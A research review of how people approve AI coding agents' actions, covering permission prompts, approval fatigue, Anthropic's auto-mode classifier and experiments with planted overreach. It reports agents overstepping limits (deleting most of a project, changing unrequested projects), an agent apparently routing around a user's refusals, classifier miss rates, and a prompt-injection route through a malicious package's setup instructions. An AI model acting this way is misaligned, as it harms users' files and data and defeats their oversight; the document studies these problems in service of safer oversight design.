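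Acceptance is a poor guide to quality. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. Developers in those sessions kept 65% of what the agent wrote, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. When they ran a standard security scanner over the changes, code from the sessions where agents wrote almost everything introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves.

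### Reports of damaged files

The usage figures don't measure what people lost when approval failed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Harm was confirmed in 158 of the 290 reports, and the others describe a working attack or a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

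User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a real decision. At least six reports fall into both groups.

One of the uninformative prompts came from Codex, after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. Codex asked permission to run a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed one word, but few people could have confirmed that by reading it. A short command can be just as opaque. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, where the user can't tell from the command what the script will do, as with the bakery's `clean.py`.

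In another report, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The user had meant to permit only that clean-up, but the setting stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues could not measure how well approval works overall because their collection is missing successful reviews. A person who reads a prompt and refuses a harmful command has no incident to report. It is also unknown how many of the 80 automatic approvals a person would have refused. User review was rarely the only factor. The agent's model contributed to the incident in 168 reports, and the program around it, including its filters and sandboxes, contributed in 218. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

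They propose changing what the user approves. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen which files it added, altered or deleted. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes hadn't reached the real files, so the user could still reject them. This wouldn't help with a leaked password or a sent email, and YoloFS still has to ask before the agent reads a file containing secrets.

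### How automatic review works

Anthropic gave most approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this "auto mode" as a research preview on 24 March, and all users could choose it from 10 July. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, on the news site 9to5Mac, that it became the default on 14 August, at first for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Sessions still start with manual prompts in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

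Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action, permits it or demands a prompt usually settles the matter. Very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, have no effect in auto mode.
2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder go ahead without further review, with some exceptions for sensitive locations.
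3. The second model, called the classifier, checks nearly everything else before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files that the agent has read, so persuasive text in them can't sway it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
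5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Once the person approves the action in question, automatic review resumes.

The version that Anthropic described in March did step 3 in two passes. The first was fast, gave only a yes or no, and leaned towards blocking. The second was slower and reasoned about the actions the first had blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

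The second pass also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases of overreach, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is the problem of authorization from the theory of consent. Anthropic had not found a way to fix it through instructions without causing worse errors elsewhere. It concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched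 approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

### Flagged sessions and the case for automatic review

By August Anthropic was making the stronger claim that automatic review matched or beat manual approval on every measure it had tested. One measure came from real use, and another came from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer planted commands than the classifier did.

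For the second, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The share in auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower than with manual approval at every other severity Anthropic tested.

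These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or how often its systems flagged auto mode and manual sessions. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode across all sessions. If they flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks.

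The two groups of users also differed, because auto mode was still a preview that people had to choose, and those who chose it may have been more cautious or had different work to do. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it classified manual sessions in which a broad "always allow" rule had let the harmful command run without a prompt. Such rules were common by June, so some of the harm under "manual approval" may have come from commands that no person saw. The model's grades are also uncertain, because Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders.

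Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result of this comparison. Longer unattended runs make its models more useful, and in the same post it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Its account is more credible because it also published unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate. But outsiders can't recompute the comparison. It supports the conclusion that manual approval, as people used it, let through a lot of serious harm, but it is weak evidence of how much safer automatic review is.

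The software developer Simon Willison accepts the case against constant prompts but doubts that automatic review is safe enough. Willison (2026) notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 such scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode. No attack succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

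That test also calls for caution because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, leaving the classifier almost nothing to catch. With the safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. A two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

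Willison also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a third-party package tell the agent to download some files before testing, but the command they give actually runs a second, malicious package that steals the user's data. Anthropic's published rules partly address this, since the classifier blocks downloading and running code by default. But the rules allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists, and one of those could be malicious. A person shown only the package's name would do no better. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which protects the user even when the reviewer is wrong. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

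### Automatic review for everyone else

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's products include Cowork, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* presents as a way to use Claude Code's abilities for work other than coding, so the change is likely to reach many people who have never opened a terminal. Anthropic acknowledges that its August safety data come only from Claude Code. For programmers, delegation has gone further. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a trial service that can approve routine code changes under a policy the team has written.

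Some users of the Claude chatbot may have had automatic review before the announcement without knowing it. Claude had created the email draft despite the "Needs approval" setting. Michael and Roesner checked the browser's technical log and found the request marked as needing no approval. They concluded that a model had approved it without notifying the user.

If the apps run checks in the same order as Claude Code, those checks protect the bakery owner less than they would a developer. An agent that edited `customers.csv` directly would never trigger the classifier. Anthropic justifies this exemption on the grounds that developers can review such edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, but the owner probably doesn't have version control. If the agent ran `clean.py` instead, the classifier would check the command and the script, but it could reasonably allow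 both because she asked the agent to remove the duplicates and send the emails. It has no way to detect that wholesale customers pay different prices.

Someone would have to ask her whether to merge the café's two entries or keep both. She could answer at once, and neither the classifier nor a developer could decide it for her. But in auto mode, Claude Code steers the agent towards continuing without clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly depends on them.

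## What developers and non-programmers say they do

Usage records show which button people pressed, but researchers have to ask people what they were looking at or why they answered as they did. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. All participants worked in software and had used AI agents, and 12 of the interviewees used Claude Code.

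Eight survey respondents said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so they skipped the questions about it, and the figures for permission requests come from the other 107. The eight may have switched prompts off, or they may have been the least attentive people in the sample.

### How developers answer a request

When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look for one detail, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% concentrating on the command or title. Some respondents gave more than one answer.

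The answers also shift with the wording of the question. When asked more generally about their attention, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 said this but did not say they read requests carefully. Similarly, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, but only 25.2% described their attention as limited or declining. Salerno and colleagues think even the 33.6% is probably too low, because it is self-reported.

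The interviews suggest why one developer might give both kinds of answer. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests, the same habituation seen with older warnings. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancels out the time the agent saves. A developer who says "I read requests carefully" may be honestly describing what they do when they have time.

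Developers also supervise agents outside the approval prompt. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits beforehand. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little monitoring. Someone who approves by default may still catch a bad change afterwards, but this helps only if the change can still be undone.

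### The cues developers use

Few of the interviewees described working out everything a command would do. They relied on cues that told them when to look harder or refuse. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The table lists the main cues and how far the bakery owner could use each one.

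| Cue | What developers reported | What the bakery owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | 98.1% are more willing to allow read-only access; 69.2% are less willing to allow deletion | Only what the prompt tells her in plain words |
| Scope | 81.3% are more willing when access has clear limits | She knows her own files, but not what else a script can reach |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% are less willing when a request doesn't match the task | She knows the goal best, but can't always connect a technical step to it |
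| Reversibility | Interviewees considered whether they could undo the action | She may not know whether a copy exists |
| Surroundings | 82.2% are more willing when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | She probably doesn't know whether there is a sandbox |
| Familiarity | 57.0% are more willing when they trust the tool or its maker | She can build this up, mostly from results she can see |

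The last column is an inference, because Salerno and colleagues studied only software practitioners. The owner is best at judging whether a request fits the task. If the agent asked to open the staff payroll, she would see that it had no reason to do so. But if it asked to install `pandas`, a widely used Python package for handling tables, she might well refuse because the request seems unrelated to her customers, whereas a developer would recognise it as an ordinary step in cleaning up a customer list. Her legitimate approval rate would fall even though she was paying attention and using a sensible cue.

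These cues can also mislead developers. Reading a file can't damage it, but an agent that has read a list of passwords may be able to send it somewhere. Many respondents seem to recognise this, since 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Familiarity is a weaker cue than it feels, because a developer who has seen fifty harmless requests to run tests has learned little about whether an unusual request to change a live database is safe.

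Some of the developers' firmest rules wouldn't help the owner. For instance, 58.9% said they would never allow access to email or other personal information. That rule is easy to follow if the agent only writes code, but the owner has asked the agent to email every customer. She can't refuse email access outright, so she has to judge the message and its recipients.

### What non-programmers check

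*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey comparing people with and without programming experience, though it covers AI-written code, not permission prompts. All 162 respondents practised "vibe coding", which means describing the software they want, running what the AI produces, and asking again if it doesn't work. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool.

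The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept 54 people in each of three groups. Non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience but had used AI to create or change code. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects. Professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code in a job or research. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median for each group.

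| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| I trust AI code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
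| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The groups also tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right but behave incorrectly. But non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond by asking the AI to try again, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't follow the code.

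Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap, in which people at every level know that AI-written code can be bad but need experience to act on that knowledge. This gives modest support to the hypothesis that non-technical users fail mainly because they can't evaluate what they see. Group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in prompting again and 7% in giving up. Someone can also agree that AI code is often fragile without being able to find the fragile part. And prompting again may be an efficient way to fix an error, as Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge.

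On a separate question about how often they check AI-written code before using it, about 45% of professionals said always, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said never. So non-developers may also check less often, even though all three groups gave the same median answer about careful testing. "Testing or reviewing" could mean different things to them. A professional might read the code, while a non-developer might run it and see whether the result looks right. That works well enough for a small game, but running `clean.py` destroys the old list.

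The three labels no longer predicted any of the three behaviours that had differed between the groups once the researchers accounted for how long people had used these tools, how many hours a week they spent vibe coding, and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI checked more often and prompted again less. But practice is much of what separates professionals from non-developers, and 46.3% of non-developers never coded without AI. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a remaining difference between the groups. Still, a product that adapts its prompts to users would probably do better to use how often they read or write code than their job titles.

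### What people ask of an interface

One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while debugging with it. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The developer suspected it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with them.

Users often want an agent to find another route when they refuse an action, since an agent that gave up at every "no" would be of little use. But a user who says "no" may be refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. For example, Salerno and colleagues distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding anything that requires the password. They recommend that products let people choose which kind of refusal they mean.

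The bakery owner could run into the same problem. Suppose she refuses to let the agent send its email because the wholesale prices are wrong. The agent might then try to publish the same prices through her newsletter service, even though she meant that no customer should see them yet. She could explain this in a comment, but she would have to rely on the model to comply.

Salerno and colleagues also want products to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. This broke no permission rule but was plainly overreach. A prompt that compared each action with the original request might have caught it.

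Prompts should also explain whether an action can be undone, and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. This would give the owner information that developers often work out themselves from what they know about backups and version control. The researchers also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline.

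Many developers also want better records, with 57.9% asking for persistent information or audit logs and 45.8% wanting to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. However, 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, are tired or find there is too much of it. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest making important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources used more prominent, rather than simply showing more. Fawzy and colleagues' respondents, with or without programming experience, also asked for clear explanations, early warnings about errors and guidance as the work proceeds.

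People who are new to oversight may not know what to ask for until they have tried it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, therefore had participants oversee an AI system before designing an interface for it. The four workshops involved six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all of whom had marked student work. The system awarded points for test answers, but it was not an agent and did not request permission to act.

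Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking the tests again themselves and later described this as inefficient and frustrating. When they designed their own interfaces on paper, all four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that a person could concentrate on the important ones, such as unusual answers, those the AI was unsure about, and those from students who might fail because of an error.

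Two groups left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test and provided only a button to finish the whole job, because they thought that deciding on every item would draw them back into marking. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

An agent's interface could borrow this idea for changes that are easy to reverse. The bakery owner might review all the proposed deletions together, with the doubtful ones at the top, instead of answering a prompt for each. This would work poorly for the emails, which she can't take back. Marks can wait until someone has checked them, and Faas and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to work that needs real-time intervention.

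Participants also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, how reliable the AI was on different kinds of question, and how it had reached its marks. They hoped to discuss odd cases with other overseers. Some wanted to treat the AI as a colleague, and one group made it a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features may make people more biased or too ready to rely on the system. A pleasant interface can still make its user a worse reviewer, and the workshops didn't test whether any of the paper designs helped people find more errors.

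### Stated and measured understanding

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% expressed doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to answer in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent. Several said they could follow what an agent produced but not how it decided what to do.

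An experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare what people say they understand with what they can show. The researchers asked 54 computer science students at two American colleges to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent or a chatbot, both using GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The agent edited the code and presented its changes as diffs to accept or reject. The chatbot offered only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

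Afterwards, students answered up to twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the extracts included in each question. Agent users had built more accurate games in less time than chatbot users, but they understood their code less well. For some questions, students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their own program. Agent users were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while chatbot users were right 96% of the time. When students were asked what a piece of their code was for, agent users were right 63% of the time and chatbot users 86%.

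The two groups scored almost the same, 74% and 75%, on a third kind of question, which asked how the game would behave if someone changed a particular line. These questions are the closest to a permission prompt, which also requires a person to predict the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood the game's behaviour without knowing the code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people lose familiarity with their code than that they lose the ability to judge a proposed change.

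Students' scores also varied with how they reviewed the agent's changes. The six who at some point let changes through automatically by typing another prompt answered 61.5% of the questions correctly on average. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%, and those who used "Accept All" averaged 66.4%. A student could belong to more than one group.

The researchers didn't assign students a style of review, and the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the experiment (71% against 60%). The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but the sample is too small to confirm it without further study. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. If the pattern is real, careful reviewing helps, but it doesn't replace the understanding that comes from writing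 the code.

The students judged their own understanding fairly well. Agent users rated theirs lower than chatbot users did, and self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores across both groups. Some of that reflects the difference between the groups, so it may overstate how well students could rank themselves against others using the same tool. The students were also rating their understanding of one program they had just finished. Developers who say they understand agents in general are making a much broader judgment, and Salerno and colleagues had no test to check it against.

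People who know about a weakness don't necessarily change what they do. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Others felt no need to review because they could see the game working. But a working game was not reliable evidence that they understood the code. Among agent users, scores on the web programming quiz predicted how well students understood their code, but not how well their first version worked. A non-programmer who judges software by running it could easily be satisfied with a program she doesn't understand.

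Interviews and surveys are good for learning which cues people notice, which requests they refuse on principle and why they stopped reading prompts. They can't measure how often people approve unsafe actions, because people can't report approving a harmful command if they didn't recognise it as harmful. Balepur and colleagues' experiment can't measure this either, because it included no planted harmful requests.

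## Experiments on approving one action at a time

In two experiments from August 2026, researchers measured how many bad requests people approve by planting such requests in permission prompts. The participants in one experiment were doing a coding task, and those in the other came from outside the software industry.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

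Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The classifier allowed 6 commands that testers refused. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
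|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester had checked everything the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise. A second reviewer is most useful when she catches what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did. That might change with subtler harms, such as the bakery's email with the wrong wholesale prices.

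Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. In the bakery example, where one script in a hundred would cause a £600 loss, a drop like this would cut the average loss prevented per prompt from £1.02 to 30p.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, or their way of working may have produced more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command early or late, or how the vendor chose when to show it.

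Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of accepting, like the users Böhme and Köpsell studied. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have thought nothing in a test environment needed protecting.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change over several months of code review. It tracks how often reviewers approved pull requests from agents and from people in the same projects. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of the people's. By June, they were approving the agents' requests more often, by ten percentage points. Their approval of people's requests fell over the same period, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. But coding agents were improving at the time, and better code may explain some of the extra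 approvals.

### How far the testers resemble developers

It isn't clear how many of the testers were developers. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. If many of them rarely read commands at work, the 13.6% is weaker evidence of how professionals behave.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A developer who knows that a database holds real customer records, and who would have to deal with losing them, has a reason to stop at a command that would erase it. The testers didn't have that knowledge or that worry. But people may also be more careful than usual when they know they're being evaluated, so the experiment could underestimate or overestimate how careful people are in ordinary work.

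Some of the testers may have relied on ways other than the prompt to catch problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that approval requests get less scrutiny from developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited what their agents did.

The biggest omission is that Anthropic hasn't published how often the testers refused harmless prompts. The testers answered many of these prompts in the same sessions, so the vendor may well have the figure.

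### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people more like the bakery owner and recorded their answers to both kinds of request. Yan recruited 113 US residents aged 18 to 90 through the paid research platform UserTesting. The study excluded people who worked in the software industry but had no other rule about background, so hobby programmers could take part.

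Each participant supervised an assistant through a scripted day. It sorted an inbox and a calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the trip plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the goals the participant had been given. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, were overreach. The screen described every action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved. The technical name of the tool appeared only if the participant opened a "more info" box. No real accounts or money were involved, and participants took about 11 minutes on average.

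Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving everything** (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review** (44 people): a model had sorted the actions in advance. Eight ran automatically and the participant decided the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules** (35 people): before the day began, the participant set one standing rule for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". Five required actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

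| | Approving everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the model-review group, the model passed every case of overreach to the participant, so overreach ran only when a person approved it. These participants made only ten decisions and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds in the group asked to approve every action, but they blocked no more overreach. They may have taken longer only because the model had already removed the easiest decisions. Eighteen short prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting them to ten couldn't have helped much.

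### What people allowed

This table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approving everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
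| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport. Yan counts this as overreach because the user hadn't asked for a call, but many people would welcome one. Without the call, the group asked to approve every action would have blocked about 68% of the overreach. The other actions are better tests, but even with those, a person may read "Add $12 travel insurance" and decide she wants it. She would then be giving valid consent to something she hadn't asked for.

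The severity of an action had surprisingly little effect on whether people allowed it. In the group asked about every action, 12 of 34 people allowed the assistant to delete a timesheet permanently, and the same number allowed the travel insurance, although insurance can usually be cancelled and a permanent deletion can't be undone. The timesheet didn't belong to the participants, who might have been more careful with one of their own.

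Some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. In the rules group, 56 prompts involved overreach that the participant had said an assistant should never commit. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or not connected the prompt with their earlier answer. Yan's data can't show which explanation is right.

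### Why people's own rules stopped less

The group that used standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), even though standing rules should suit a non-technical user. The bakery owner may not understand `--in-place`, but she knows whether she wants an assistant deleting things without asking. A rule about deletion would also apply to every tool that can delete something, so she wouldn't have to learn their names.

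Participants mostly didn't decide in advance what to permit. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, users had approved 133 at the prompt. The rules themselves did little harm, and the difference between the groups came from how people answered the prompts. If this group had refused as large a share of its prompts as the group asked to approve every action, the rules and prompts together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than asking about every action did.

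One possible reason is selection. The strictest participants had chosen "never" for some categories and so didn't see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. This matters most for private data, where 10 of the 35 chose "never". But selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused every overreach action that didn't reach a prompt, the group would still have approved 54% of all its overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Seeing fewer prompts doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the model-review group saw about as few and approved much less. Perhaps people who have just set their own limits assume a request that still reaches them has already been vetted, but nobody has tested this.

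It is easier to understand why so many participants chose "ask". A participant who set spending to "never" would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride she needed. With "allow", the assistant would have bought both. Only a narrower rule, perhaps one based on the amount or the purpose, could have separated them, and the interface didn't offer any. The "never" rules that people did set blocked 11 required actions. Broad categories don't fully explain the choice, though, because 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the simulated day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing they needed. They couldn't have known this in advance, so it was sensible to keep the decision open.

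Yan concludes that "ask" leaves the protection to a later decision, which may be worse, so it is not the cautious middle option it appears to be. Yan suggests that an interface could show examples of what each rule would send back to the user, or could use repeated answers to propose a narrower rule. For example, if the bakery owner kept approving emails to her flour supplier, the agent might offer to stop asking about that one address. This would need care, because Salerno and colleagues warn about treating repeated approvals as a preference.

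A working product would also have to decide which rule covers which tool. Yan assigned the 18 actions to categories by hand for the experiment, and separately tested a model that sorts tools by their names and descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. A user who had chosen "never delete anything" could therefore still lose files to a tool with a vague description.

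Participants did not notice that the rules protected them less. All three groups reported feeling highly in control. Yan also had them rate effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system, and none of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the other two. A company that only asked users whether they felt in control would not have discovered that the rules were the weakest design.

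### How firm Yan's result is

Yan preregistered the study, publishing the measures, exclusions and planned analyses before collecting the data to test them. Both directional predictions failed. Rules didn't match people's earlier preferences better than model review did, and they didn't reliably save time compared with approving everything. Setting up four rules took about half a minute, which used up much of the time participants saved on prompts. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people would set the rules only once.

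The measure of overreach was preregistered, but the analysis of how people's rules led to it was exploratory. When Yan applied a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, the rules group still did worse than approving everything by a statistically reliable margin, but the difference between the rules group and model review was no longer statistically reliable.

The software randomly assigned only the first 100 people to the three designs. Too few ended up in the rules group, so Yan recruited 19 of its 35 members separately. Without those 19, the rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the later recruits didn't create the effect. But that comparison includes only 16 people who used rules.

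Yan is also the paper's only author, so one person decided which actions counted as overreach, wrote the scripts and analysed the results. Yan worked without institutional backing or a formal ethics review. The code and anonymised records are public, so others can check the analysis. Whether the airport call was overreach is a judgement that more data won't settle, but the main finding doesn't depend on it, because the rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven actions.

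### How well reviewers told good from bad

Yan's data contain both figures needed for d′, the measure of how well a reviewer distinguishes bad requests from good ones. The group that approved everything blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused 5.9% of the required actions:

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8

By this measure, these participants did almost as well as the "discerning" reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ was 2. Their d′ pools the answers of 34 people, each of whom saw only seven bad actions. Allowing for chance alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1, and the range would be wider if it also accounted for each person answering many times.

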